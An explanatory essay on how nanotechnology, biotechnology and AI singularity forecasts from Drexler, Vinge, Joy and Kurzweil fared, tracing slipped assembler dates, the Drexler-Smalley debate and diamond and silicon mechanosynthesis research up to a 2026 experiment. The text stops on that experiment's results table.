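# Why nanotechnology and biotechnology singularity forecasts faded while AI forecasts grew

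## What did the nanotechnology, biotechnology and AI forecasts claim?

An acceleration forecast is a prediction that a technology will speed up its own improvement and so transform the world within a few decades. From the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, a small number of engineers, computer scientists and science-fiction writers made such forecasts about nanotechnology, biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). They generally expected the three technologies to arrive at around the same time and speed up each other's development. Several used "Singularity" to mean the point at which technological change becomes too fast for people today to foresee what follows.

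Some of the dates given for nanotechnology and biotechnology have passed without the promised change. Others are still ahead, but those forecasts have already lost most of their followers, while the AI forecasts have gained new ones. To judge whether AI forecasters are repeating an old mistake, we need to know what the earlier forecasters predicted and where they went wrong.

### What "nanotechnology" meant

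A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. The University of Rochester's *What is Nanotechnology?* gives the thickness of a sheet of paper as about 100,000 nanometres and the width of a gold atom as about a third of a nanometre. A machine part ten nanometres wide would therefore be about thirty gold atoms wide.

The idea of molecular machinery reached a wide public in 1986, when the American engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*. The book contrasted "bulk technology", which moves atoms in huge numbers and includes everything from chipped flint to silicon chips, with nanotechnology, which would handle atoms and molecules individually. Chemists mostly work in bulk too. They mix reactants and let the molecules collide at random, so if a large molecule has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface, they can seldom replace one particular atom. A machine could do so by holding the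 large molecule and pressing a small one against the right spot. Making chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules is called mechanosynthesis, and using it to build whole products is called molecular manufacturing.

Drexler called the machine that would do this work an "assembler". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of machines that copy themselves, quotes a description of it as a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads instructions from a tape. Conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm changes the tools at its tip and pushes each piece into place, where it bonds on contact. Drexler had in mind roughly the speed of fast enzymes, which handle almost a million molecules a second. An assembler could make nearly anything that engineers can design and physical law permits, including more assemblers. *Kinematic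 Self-Replicating Machines* points out that Drexler conceded in his own notes that some possible structures would stay out of reach.

Other people were already using the word differently. A 1990 critique in Whole Earth Review contrasted Drexler's microscopic robots with two other usages. The head of a fabrication laboratory at Cornell University meant applying chip-making techniques to smaller and smaller devices, and a chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology meant synthetic organic chemistry. A broad usage became standard. *About Nanotechnology*, published by the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative, defines the field as the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, a scale at which some materials are stronger, more reactive or better at conducting heat than they are in bulk. A powder or a coating can qualify under this definition,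 even if it can't position molecules or copy itself. Nanotechnology in this sense is widely used, but nobody has yet built an assembler.

### Four founding texts

Drexler began his case with molecular machines that already exist. Every living cell contains ribosomes, which follow instructions in a strand of RNA to link amino acids into a protein. Biologists had separated ribosomes into more than fifty molecules and mixed these in a test tube to form working ribosomes again, so ribosomes evidently need no special life force. Drexler also used examples from cells to answer physical worries, such as that heat would jiggle molecules and cause errors. Despite this jiggling, the DNA-copying machinery in some cells, which proofreads its work, makes fewer than one error in 100 billion operations.

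Genetic engineers could already write DNA and have bacteria make the matching protein. He predicted that they would learn to design new proteins as machine parts, then use the protein machines to build sturdier ones of metal, ceramic or diamond, and eventually reach assemblers, with each step earning back its cost. He expected assemblers within ten to fifty years, and compared their effect to the industrial revolution, antibiotics and nuclear weapons arriving all at once.

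The ribosome is good evidence that a molecular machine can follow instructions, but it doesn't show that one can place carbon atoms in a diamond. Drexler granted that no cell makes diamond fibre. He argued that life had specialised in protein early on and could never stop its molecular machinery to rebuild it for another material.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge focused on minds rather than materials. He listed four ways a smarter-than-human intelligence might appear: a computer, a large network that "wakes up", a person working in very close connection with a computer, or a biologically improved human brain. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge based his dates mainly on that trend continuing. He wrote that he would be surprised if such an intelligence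 appeared before 2005 or after 2030. In his forecast, the smarter minds then take over research, including research into making still smarter minds. Vinge credited this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had written in the 1960s of an "intelligence explosion".

Vinge also described what would happen if his forecast failed. If single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, the hardware of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case, he thought, chip performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. The world would have some very powerful computers but no runaway growth in machine intelligence.

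Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, believed much of this, and it frightened him. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in *Wired* in April 2000. In a reply, Karin (2000) summarised Joy's worry that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might leave humanity with no future. Joy argued that, unlike earlier dangerous technologies, engineered organisms, nanomachines and robots could copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could multiply. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research, a policy he called relinquishment.

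In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) rejected Joy's remedy but defended the premise behind it. When a Nobel laureate dismissed Joy's fears on the grounds that self-copying nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that a hundred years of progress would take only 25. So Joy, one of the period's leading pessimists, and Kurzweil, one of its leading optimists, held much the same view of what was technically coming but disagreed about what to do.

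Kurzweil (2005), *The Singularity Is Near*, gave the fullest statement of the combined forecast. It covers the three technologies in one chapter, "GNR: Three Overlapping Revolutions". GNR stands for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and by robotics Kurzweil meant AI, as the section heading "Robotics: Strong AI" shows. The revolutions overlap because each helps the others. Biotechnology would start to reverse ageing, and microscopic robots in the body would complete the reversal. Molecular circuits would give AI faster hardware.

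Kurzweil expected machines that could pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s. He also expected nanotechnology-based devices to make almost any product from cheap raw materials and information in the same decade. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, gives his two best-known dates as 2029 for an AI that can do everything a person can and 2045 for the Singularity.

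The biotechnology forecasts included drugs that would let people eat as much as they want without gaining weight. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, guessed that such drugs would exist in fifty years. Kurzweil thought five to ten years was more likely, since researchers had already produced this effect in mice by blocking one gene.

### The law of accelerating returns

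Kurzweil's confidence about dates came from what he called the law of accelerating returns, a claim about technology in general. According to this law, the products of one round of innovation become the tools for the next, so progress multiplies by some factor in each period instead of adding a fixed amount. His example in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) was the computer. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, and later engineers used existing computers to design new ones.

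Kurzweil added that as a technology gets cheaper and more useful, people invest more in it, which raises the growth rate itself. He argued that each method eventually reaches its limits, but engineers then switch to another and growth continues. He counted Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the fifth such method in computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected it to end by 2019 and another method to replace it.

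His best evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The computing speed a given sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001.

For technology as a whole, Kurzweil put the doubling time at a decade, and the reply to the Nobel laureate follows by arithmetic. Credit each decade with the speed it reaches by its end. The first ten years then hold 20 years of progress at the old rate, the next ten hold 40, and the five after that hold another 40, which makes a century of progress in 25 years. Run the same sum over a hundred years and it comes to about 20,000 years of progress, which is Kurzweil's figure for the twenty-first century. (Smooth compounding gives roughly 30 years and 15,000 years instead. Little in the argument hangs on the difference.)

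Sometimes this way of thinking works very well. In 1990, as Kurzweil recounted, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and some doubted that anyone could finish it in fifteen years. But a ten-thousandfold increase takes only a little over thirteen doublings, so fifteen years is enough if capacity doubles every year.

Some descriptions of the law are mathematically loose. Kurzweil wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", but an exponential curve has no knee, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the chart. Exponential growth also never reaches a mathematical singularity, a point where a quantity goes to infinity, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. Kurzweil conceded this, and said that growth would stay finite but would look like a rupture to people with unenhanced brains.

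A more serious problem is that Kurzweil stretched his evidence. The century-long record is for computing. He also had exponential trends for DNA sequencing, communications and the resolution of brain scans, among other things, but those measure tools for handling information, not cures or manufactured goods. He based his rule that a new method takes over when an old one reaches its limits mostly on computing, where he counted four such changes. To cover technology as a whole, he used lists of milestones in biological and technological history. The gaps between milestones shrink from two billion years (the origin of life to complex cells) to fourteen years (the personal computer to the World Wide Web). But people who compile such lists know far more about recent events than ancient ones, so they will tend to find acceleration whether or not it is there.

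### Three shared supports

The nanotechnology, biotechnology and AI forecasts all relied on an example from nature showing that something similar was possible, an exponential trend and a feedback loop, but these were much stronger in some fields than in others.

Nanotechnology and biotechnology forecasts used the cell as their existence proof, and AI forecasts used the brain. Evolution had produced both over billions of years without a designer, so it seemed likely that engineers could do at least as well. This is a strong argument that such technologies are possible, but it doesn't show how long people will need to build them.

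AI forecasts had the strongest trend data, with decades of figures on the price of computing. Biotechnology forecasts could point to the speed of reading DNA. Nanotechnology forecasts had the weakest trend data. In Drexler's scheme, the number of assemblers grows exponentially once they can copy themselves, but that growth can't begin until somebody builds the first one. To forecast progress up to that point, Kurzweil had to rely on the general doubling of technology.

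The nanotechnology and AI forecasts also described direct feedback loops, in which assemblers would build assemblers and AI would design AI. In biotechnology, better laboratory tools help researchers make better tools, but curing a patient does not speed up the next cure. Biotechnology would have a complete loop only if biologists made researchers smarter, as in the biological route on Vinge's list.

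### Four claims in one forecast

People who argue about an acceleration forecast are often arguing about different pieces of it. Any such forecast contains four claims:

1. The thing is possible, in that no law of nature forbids it.
2. There is a path to it from present technology, by steps that people can take and will pay for.
3. It comes by a certain date.
4. It changes the world when it comes.

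Here is how the three families fill them in.

| Claim | Nanotechnology | Biotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | Ribosomes already build molecules from instructions | Cells run on genetic instructions that people can edit | Brains are physical systems that think |
| Path | Designed proteins, then sturdier machines, then assemblers | Faster reading of genes, then new drugs and gene therapies | Faster hardware, then software modelled on the brain |
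| Date | Ten to fifty years from 1986 (Drexler) | Drugs against weight gain by about 2015 (Kurzweil) | 2005 to 2030 (Vinge); 2029 (Kurzweil) |
| Consequence | Cheap production of almost any object | Lives as long as people want | Minds that outthink people and design their successors |

Some of these claims can fail while others hold. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose argued against the possibility of thinking machines, and if they are right, the other claims about AI fail too. The space shuttle proved possible, but as Drexler noted, forecasts of its first launch and its cost were off by several years and billions of dollars. The path to a technology is just as hard to predict. The physicist Richard Feynman saw in 1959 that tiny machines could in principle put atoms wherever a chemist wanted them. Biochemists later learned to make DNA to order without such machines,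 using chemical methods he had not foreseen. On the last claim, Vinge thought that without superhuman minds, the world might get a glut of technical riches and never properly absorb them.

The forecast is true only if all four claims are true, so someone who is 80% sure of each one, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% sure of the forecast.

Drexler made a similar distinction between what is possible, achievable and desirable. He argued that one can predict the limits natural law sets on technology, but not the route to them or the speed of progress, and that people who try to predict times and costs accurately generally fail. Two chapters earlier, he had given his own range of ten to fifty years. His argument about ribosomes and chemical bonds does not depend on that range, so a missed date does not refute it.

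## When was molecular manufacturing supposed to arrive?

Most people who predicted when the assembler would arrive chose a date between 2000 and 2030. Many of those dates have passed, and some forecasters switched to later dates as their original ones approached.

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler gave a range of ten to fifty years, or 1996 to 2036, which has not yet ended. Later writers often say the book predicted thirty years, the middle of that range. Drexler disliked being asked for a date. When Senator Al Gore asked him at a hearing in 1992 what to expect by 2010, he replied that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how fast a research programme would progress. He still said that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications, which would have meant about 2007.

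In 1994, Drexler gave two estimates of when molecular manufacturing would arrive. He thought people counting on the benefits should plan on waiting 20 years, while people who feared that a competitor would get there first should plan on ten. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, describes this as about the clearest statement anyone made in the institute's first decade. Drexler called both estimates conservative, and they can be, since each guards against a different mistake. But we can't tell from either which year he thought most likely.

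### Wired's poll

He named a single year in 1995, when *Wired* magazine asked five experts when they expected the first assembler.

| Expert | Assembler expected |
|---|---|
| Richard Smalley | 2000 |
| Robert Birge | 2005 |
| J. Storrs Hall | 2010 |
| K. Eric Drexler | 2015 |
| Donald Brenner | 2025 |
| Mean | 2011 |

Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who later became the best-known critic of molecular manufacturing, gave the earliest date. Drexler, its best-known advocate, gave a later date than three of the other four forecasters.

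Only five people answered, and their guesses spanned 25 years, but all five were too early. If they had guessed independently, and each had been as likely to guess late as early, the chance of that would be 1 in 32. Their guesses probably weren't independent, though, because people interested enough in assemblers to answer such a poll had mostly read the same few books. An error in those books could have made all five guess too early.

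### Dates that moved

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), an advocacy group founded in December 2002, wanted governments to prepare for molecular manufacturing. In 2003 it forecast that the technology might exist by 2010, likely would by 2015 and almost certainly would by 2020. That August, its research director, Chris Phoenix, allowed for a later arrival. He had very little doubt that the technology would come within three decades and thought it might take only ten years, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003).

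By early 2008 the group had changed its dates. Treder (2008), in *CRN at Five Years Old*, gave the new ones: the technology might exist by 2010 to 2015, more plausibly by 2015 to 2020, and almost certainly by 2020 to 2025. Treder put the shift at about five years, and the group had been going for about five years. In 2003 the "likely" date had been twelve years away. In 2008 the far end of the new range, 2020, was twelve years away again. (The near ends had not moved. Someone who prefers the middle of each range would call the slip two and a half years, in which case the goal was getting closer, but at half the speed of the calendar.)

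Treder was not discouraged, because he thought mainstream scientists were moving their forecasts earlier. He said they had gone from "never" to the end of the century, then to 2050 at the earliest, and then to around 2030, and he expected the two camps to agree soon. He gave no survey to support this, and agreement would not have shown that the date was right. CRN also had a reason to favor early dates. Treder admitted that its other positions might be only of academic interest unless it could show the matter was urgent. The last of its revised dates passed in 2025.

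Kurzweil's dates moved more slowly. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) expected "full-scale nanotechnology" in the 2020s, and he kept to that decade in *The Singularity Is Near* two years later. *Robots in your veins*, Rich's review of the 2024 sequel *The Singularity Is Nearer*, reports that Kurzweil now expects microscopic robots to travel through our capillaries to the brain and connect it to the cloud in the 2030s, and to cure most disease by 2040. If those robots count as full-scale nanotechnology, the date slipped by about ten years over two decades.

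Eliezer Yudkowsky, now known for his warnings about AI, made an early forecast about molecular nanotechnology in his late teens. Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, quotes him in 1999 giving a better than 70% chance that it would be developed between 2003 and 2015. He has since acknowledged that this was badly miscalibrated, though a single miss is limited evidence of that, because something with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. Few of the other forecasters indicated even that clearly how confident they were.

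Others were less definite. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle called one to two decades from 2004 "plausible". They reported that most estimates ran from one to four decades (2014 to 2044), and that a minority of knowledgeable observers expected a longer wait. Mihail Roco, a key architect of the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative, said in 2006 that advanced applications such as nanorobotic systems would probably take 10 to 30 years.

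### A schedule with stages

Freitas and Merkle also produced the most detailed timetable, for the Nanofactory Collaboration, a project they had begun informally in 2000. They aimed to build a nanofactory, a machine perhaps small enough for a desktop, with millions of molecular assembly lines. The original idea had been free-standing assemblers that copy themselves. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, also preferred factories, calling tiny self-copying machines needlessly complex and inefficient. A nanofactory could still make the parts for another nanofactory, so the feedback loop remained.

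The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes what building a nanofactory would require. Builders would first have to form diamond-like structures by mechanosynthesis, then assemble the finished parts into gear trains, motors and computers under program control. They would then have to run millions of these assembly lines in parallel, because a single medical treatment might need billions of robots. They would also need software to design and simulate all this.

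The collaboration expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030, according to *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, a 2023 investigation by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. Freitas suggested in 2007 that molecular manufacturing might begin to produce complex medical robots by the 2020s, as quoted in the Kurzweil Library's *Mechanosynthesis toolset is important new step toward the nanofactory*. One design, the "microbivore", would destroy microbes and cancer cells, and he thought it could eliminate cancer by 2030.

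The timetable assumed ideal funding, which the Nanofactory Collaboration put at $1 million to $5 million a year. Participants actually contributed time and equipment worth about $0.2 million a year up to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. The collaboration can therefore fairly say that nobody tested its forecast, but anyone who took 2030 as a prediction about the real world also had to predict the funding.

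### What existed when the dates came

In 1993, seven years after *Engines of Creation*, molecular machines existed mainly as computer models. A magazine survey of laboratories that year, archived by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, describes designers editing molecular bearings and gears on a workstation. The structures were stable in simulations, and sceptical chemists conceded that the parts would work if someone could put the atoms in place. In 1997, three years before Smalley's date, *Wired* contributing editor David Pescovitz still wrote in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* that practical applications "remain scarce".

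By 2006, a year after Birge's date, Drexler reported that designing and making a new protein had come to take only weeks. Researchers could also design DNA strands that fold and link into million-atom structures, and make them in a single working day. These were advances on the path he had described twenty years earlier, which began with proteins. Nobody had used them to build an assembler, but Drexler wrote that molecular manufacturing "may arrive sooner than most would expect".

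Hall's date, 2010, fell in the middle of the Nanofactory Collaboration's one experimental effort. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, began a project in 2008 to try mechanosynthesis on diamond. He told titotal that ten months of work produced only a few blurry images of the surface. His team switched to silicon and used a microscope tip to flip a tiny mechanical switch, which was good science but did not involve adding any atoms.

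Drexler had given *Wired* 2015 as the year molecular manufacturing would arrive. In January of that year, he spoke to Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder studying the technology's risks. *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015) records that he did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised and properly focused effort might build them in that time. He distinguished "soft" nanotechnology, in which biological molecules assemble themselves in a solution, from "hard" nanotechnology, which uses materials like diamond. Soft structures are fairly simple to make but difficult to design. Nobody could yet make hard structures, although they are simple to design.

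Researchers had carbon nanotubes, folded DNA and microscopes that could move single atoms. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* explains that these did not count as molecular manufacturing because none of them let anyone program the manufacture of an object large enough to see.

Brenner's date of 2025 also passed. The Nanofactory Collaboration had hoped to finish its third stage in 2023. That year, titotal found that nobody had completed the first stage, and found hardly any mention of the subject in the literature after 2013. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (May 2026) reported an experiment resembling that first stage, on silicon instead of diamond.

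### What the dates rested on

Some forecasters based their dates on how quickly computer chips were shrinking. In a 1993 prediction kept in an Elon University database, Drexler wrote that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", when devices would shrink to the size of molecules. His answer to the *Wired* poll was also 2015, so he may have based it on the same trend. Patrick Arnett of IBM expected the trend to reach the atomic scale "at 2020 or so". His remark appears in a book chapter that the Foresight Institute has put online, and the chapter later describes the timetable for nanotechnology as unpredictable.

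Kurzweil projected that the key features of technology would shrink by a factor of four per decade in each dimension, from 100 nanometres in 2003 to 25 nanometres in 2013 and about 6 in 2023.

The chip trend doesn't measure progress toward an assembler, although it was well documented, which makes this look like the most scientific of the methods. Chipmakers still handle atoms in bulk, so they could shrink chip features to a single atom without being able to build an assembler. Kurzweil's argument links the two by using both meanings of "nanotechnology". He counts anything under 100 nanometres as in the nanotechnology range, then writes of "full-scale nanotechnology" that could replace the machinery of a living cell. He did note that electronics had already passed below 100 nanometres, though not yet in three-dimensional or self-assembling structures. Those structures are much of what an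 assembler would have to add.

A list of engineering stages has the advantage that outsiders can check it. By the mid-2010s they could see that the Nanofactory Collaboration had not completed its first stage, so they could doubt the later dates long before those dates arrived. Freitas and Merkle had defended this way of planning well in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. An engineer starts from the finished machine and asks what simpler machine could build it, then what could build that, until the chain reaches tools that already exist. Merkle compared the intermediate machines to base camps on a mountain. The book also warns against assuming that a glimpse of the summit means it is close.

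Such a list doesn't show how long each stage will take. Nobody had completed any of the stages, so there were no past durations to base estimates on, and the delays came from problems that weren't on the list. Moriarty ran into one such problem with diamond. His microscope depended on the arrangement of atoms at the end of its tip, which is easily spoiled. On silicon, an experimenter can usually restore the tip by pushing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team repeatedly had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back. A theorist drawing up a schedule in 2005 would have had no reason to allow a year for these repairs.

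The remaining dates were judgements, though CRN gave reasons for its forecast, which IEET's *Turn on the Nanotech High Beams* reprints. CRN said that several techniques could already make complex structures less than 20 atoms wide, that methods that carve down from large pieces were meeting methods that build up from molecules, and that companies and armies would have strong incentives to run crash programmes, perhaps in secret. These are all reasons to expect molecular manufacturing eventually, and some are reasons to expect it soon, but they are also consistent with a forecast of 2035 instead of CRN's 2015.

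Drexler's fifteen-year estimate belongs here too, as he had more or less told Gore. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson praised Drexler's science and engineering and thought that little of it was likely to be very wrong, but he called Drexler's reasoning about society "seat-of-the-pants". An arrival date is partly a claim about society, because it depends on how many people work on the problem, who pays them and whether they keep going after a bad year.

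## Did the laws of physics rule out molecular manufacturing?

Assemblers may have missed their forecast dates because they are impossible to build. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, believed this by 2001, but he was wrong about the basic chemical step. In 2026, researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, pushed pairs of carbon atoms into place on silicon and got the intended result more than nine times out of ten. The sceptics' objections have held up better on whether anyone can get from that step to a factory.

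### How mechanosynthesis should work

Mechanosynthesis needs a tool and a workpiece. The tool is a rigid molecule with a small reactive group at its tip, such as a pair of carbon atoms. The workpiece is a surface with a reactive spot, often an atom that has lost a hydrogen atom and can form a new bond.

The operator lines the tool up with the spot and presses the tool against it until the group on the tool bonds to the surface. The group is briefly bonded to both, until the operator pulls the tool away and a bond breaks. If the bond to the tool breaks, the group stays where the operator put it. If the bond to the surface breaks instead, the tool carries the group off again. The tool may also pull an atom out of the workpiece.

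So the designer's main problem is to make the right bond break first. The choice of atoms at the tip, the preparation of the surface and the temperature all affect this. The process takes place in a vacuum, because stray molecules would otherwise react with the tool before it reached its target.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley gave the earliest date for the first assembler in a 1995 *Wired* poll. In 2001, in *Scientific American*'s "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots", he answered "never" to the question of when such robots would arrive.

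In passages that Finney (2001) copied to a mailing list, Smalley pictures a robot arm adding one atom to a structure. How an atom bonds depends on all the atoms close to it, so he reasoned that the robot would have to control those too, with an extra arm for each. But the arms are also made of atoms, so they wouldn't all fit in the reaction space, which is about a nanometre across, or roughly three gold atoms wide. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that the atom would bond to the arm carrying it, so the arm often couldn't release it in the right place.

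Drexler answered Smalley in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003 with three more letters between the two men. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange. Drexler wrote that his assemblers neither had nor needed the fingers Smalley described, because they would position whole reactive molecules. While a molecule reacts, its atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing else has to hold them. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry this way.

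This is a good reply to the fat fingers argument, which would rule out the ribosome if it were sound. Smalley then made a different argument. If an assembler works like an enzyme, he wrote, it needs water, and it can't make anything that is unstable in water. Living things don't make silicon crystals, steel or titanium. If the assembler works without water, it needs a whole area of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries".

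Drexler said that his factories would use conveyors and positioning devices, not enzymes, to bring reactants together. This would prevent most side reactions, since molecules that never meet can't react. For well-chosen reactants, he expected about a million operations a second, each as reliable as a switching operation in a computer. If a reaction gave the wrong product, an engineer could change the positions, the reactants or the neighbouring groups, or choose a different product.

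Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. He agreed that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but said that most of the time it won't be the one you want. He had never seen a convincing argument that the reactions that work reliably could be anything but "a very, very short list". Chemists can only find out how many reactions work by trying them, so neither man could settle this point by letter. The claim is also much weaker than "never", because it allows that some reactions work reliably.

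Drexler had ended his first letter by quoting an old remark of Smalley's, that a scientist who says something is possible is probably underestimating how long it will take, and one who says it's impossible is probably wrong. So far the remark fits both men, since Drexler probably underestimated how long molecular manufacturing would take and Smalley was probably wrong to call it impossible.

### Heat, friction and water

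The British physicist Richard Jones was more worried about the machines than the chemistry. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), he considered a submarine small enough to travel through a blood vessel. At that size viscosity matters far more than momentum, so the submarine would have to force its way through the fluid. Molecules would bombard it from all sides, and its parts would bend at random. It would probably stick to the first surface it touched, because surface forces are very strong at that scale.

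Cells exploit the same conditions. Random jostling brings their parts together, and surface forces hold the parts in place. Drexler had argued that if evolution could do so much with soft proteins, engineers with diamond should do better. Jones argued that engineers should instead copy evolution's soft materials, because evolution has had billions of years to adapt its machines to a warm, wet world. He didn't think Drexler's rigid machines broke any physical law, but he considered them the approach least likely to succeed.

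Part of this has an answer. A Drexler-style factory would work inside a sealed vacuum, where no water could reach the machinery. But parts in a vacuum still vibrate with heat, and the factory still has to take in raw materials. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* (2005), Jones turned his doubts into research problems:

1. **Stability.** Atoms at an exposed surface often rearrange themselves. Some small diamond clusters, for example, have a graphite-like coating. Designers had mostly assumed that their gears would keep their shape.
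2. **Heat.** Drexler had calculated that the tip of a positioning arm would wander by less than the width of an atom. Jones accepted the calculation, but wanted simulations of complicated machines whose mountings wobble too.
3. **Friction.** Where it was possible to compare Drexler's estimates of sliding friction with molecular simulations, the estimates were much too low. A factory full of tiny sliding parts might overheat.
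4. **A motor.** Drexler had published the outline of an electrostatic motor, without specifying its materials or the position of each atom.
5. **An inlet.** The factory needs a valve that admits one kind of molecule and keeps out water and oxygen almost perfectly. The pumps in cell membranes are far less strict.
6. **A path.** Freitas wanted to start with scanning probe microscopes, which can move single atoms. Drexler wanted to start with soft, protein-like machines in water and move on to diamond. Jones couldn't see how anyone would cross from one to the other.

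These are reasons for doubt, and Jones did not claim they proved molecular manufacturing impossible. In the comments under his post, he said that if he had to referee a $50 million proposal to develop the technology, he would reject it but suggest spending $2 million on preliminary studies and reconsidering after two years. The Nanofactory Collaboration welcomed the criticism and worked it into a list of technical challenges it had kept since 2001.

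In his letters to Smalley, Drexler had called for an independent scientific review. The National Research Council published one in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of a report commissioned by the US government. Congress had asked about self-assembly, in which molecules jostle until they settle into a structure. The committee found that this already worked for materials and simple devices, then chose to consider Drexler's factories too.

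The committee said that the technical arguments for molecular manufacturing used accepted science but concerned devices that nobody could yet build. Researchers can calculate that a structure would be stable without knowing how to make it. The committee concluded that the range of possible reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency could not be "reliably predicted at this time", and it recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

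It compared this kind of work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space by rocket and to current studies of space elevators. A rocket put a satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator.

### Simulations on diamond

At the time of the review, the evidence about placing carbon on diamond came from computer calculations. Freitas, Merkle and their colleagues had designed a tool made of small diamond-like cages, with two germanium or silicon atoms at the tip holding a pair of carbon atoms. They calculated that the tool was stable and that the carbon pair would bond readily to a bare diamond surface.

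When the tool withdrew, leaving the carbon behind took more energy than pulling it back up, which is roughly Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem. In simulated trials, the germanium tool failed to release the carbon four times out of five, and the silicon tool failed every time. Two tools that touched could also fuse, or one could pull hydrogen off the other, so a factory would have to keep them apart.

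*Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III* (2006), a later paper by Jingping Peng, Freitas, Merkle and others, reached a much more hopeful result. Its new simulations used quantum mechanics to follow the tool step by step. This time the germanium tool worked at temperatures up to 300 kelvin, about room temperature. The silicon tool worked at 80 kelvin (about −193°C) but not at room temperature. The germanium tool could also put down a second pair of carbon atoms and then fit a third pair between the first two. When placing an isolated pair, it could miss its target by 0.05 nanometres in one direction and 0.1 in the other and still succeed.

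The same germanium tool went from usually failing to working largely because the researchers changed their method of calculation. The more detailed method deserves more trust, but a sceptic could reasonably ask what a third method would show. Only an experiment could settle whether the tool works, and the one attempt on diamond, which began in 2008, never got as far as adding an atom.

Drexler and the chemist Damian Allis proposed a different tool in *Design and Analysis of a Molecular Tool for Carbon Transfer in Mechanosynthesis* (2005). It was a stiff hydrocarbon that held a pair of carbon atoms by strained bonds, so transferring the pair would release energy. Jones thought simulation had dominated the field for too long, but he called this paper encouraging. Allis, Freitas and Merkle also co-authored the 2026 experimental work.

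### The 2026 experiments

An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal needle over a surface and measures the tiny current that crosses the gap. The last few atoms of the needle determine what experimenters can see and do with it. They often don't know how those atoms are arranged, and the arrangement can change during an experiment. A similar problem took up much of the time Moriarty's team spent on diamond.

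*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, by Megan Cowie and colleagues, describes how CBN reversed the usual arrangement of a scanning tunneling microscope. The team scattered tall molecules on a silicon surface and held a flat-ended silicon chip above them, so that each upright molecule does the job of the microscope's needle. Chemists designed these molecules, so they know which atoms are at the top. The same molecules also serve as the tools for building the carbon structures.

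Each tool has a small cage of atoms, mostly carbon, standing on three legs that bond to the silicon below. A germanium atom sits at the top of the cage, with a pair of carbon atoms attached to it. An iodine atom caps the pair and stops it from reacting too soon. The experiment runs in a vacuum at 4 kelvin (−269°C).

Hydrogen covers the surface of the chip. To place one carbon pair on it, the researchers go through these steps:

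1. They use voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms, which exposes two silicon atoms on opposite sides of a shallow trough.
2. They move the tool away from the building site and raise the voltage to strip off its iodine cap.
3. They line the tool up with the middle of the trough and set the voltage to zero, so that no current can drive the reaction.
4. They bring the surfaces together, separate them and take an image. They repeat this, going 0.05 nanometres closer each time, until the image changes.
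5. In their simulations, the carbon pair bonds to one of the silicon atoms as the surfaces meet. When they separate, its bond to the germanium breaks, and the pair tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom.
6. They move to an unused tool and take a close-up image of the result.

Cowie and colleagues repeated this to arrange nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X. Placed pairs stayed unchanged for days to weeks. The team could also press a second pair onto one already in place, forming a chain of four carbon atoms that nobody had reported before.

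In another test, a sequence of four transfers left two of these chains side by side. The team repeated each step many times.

| Step | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
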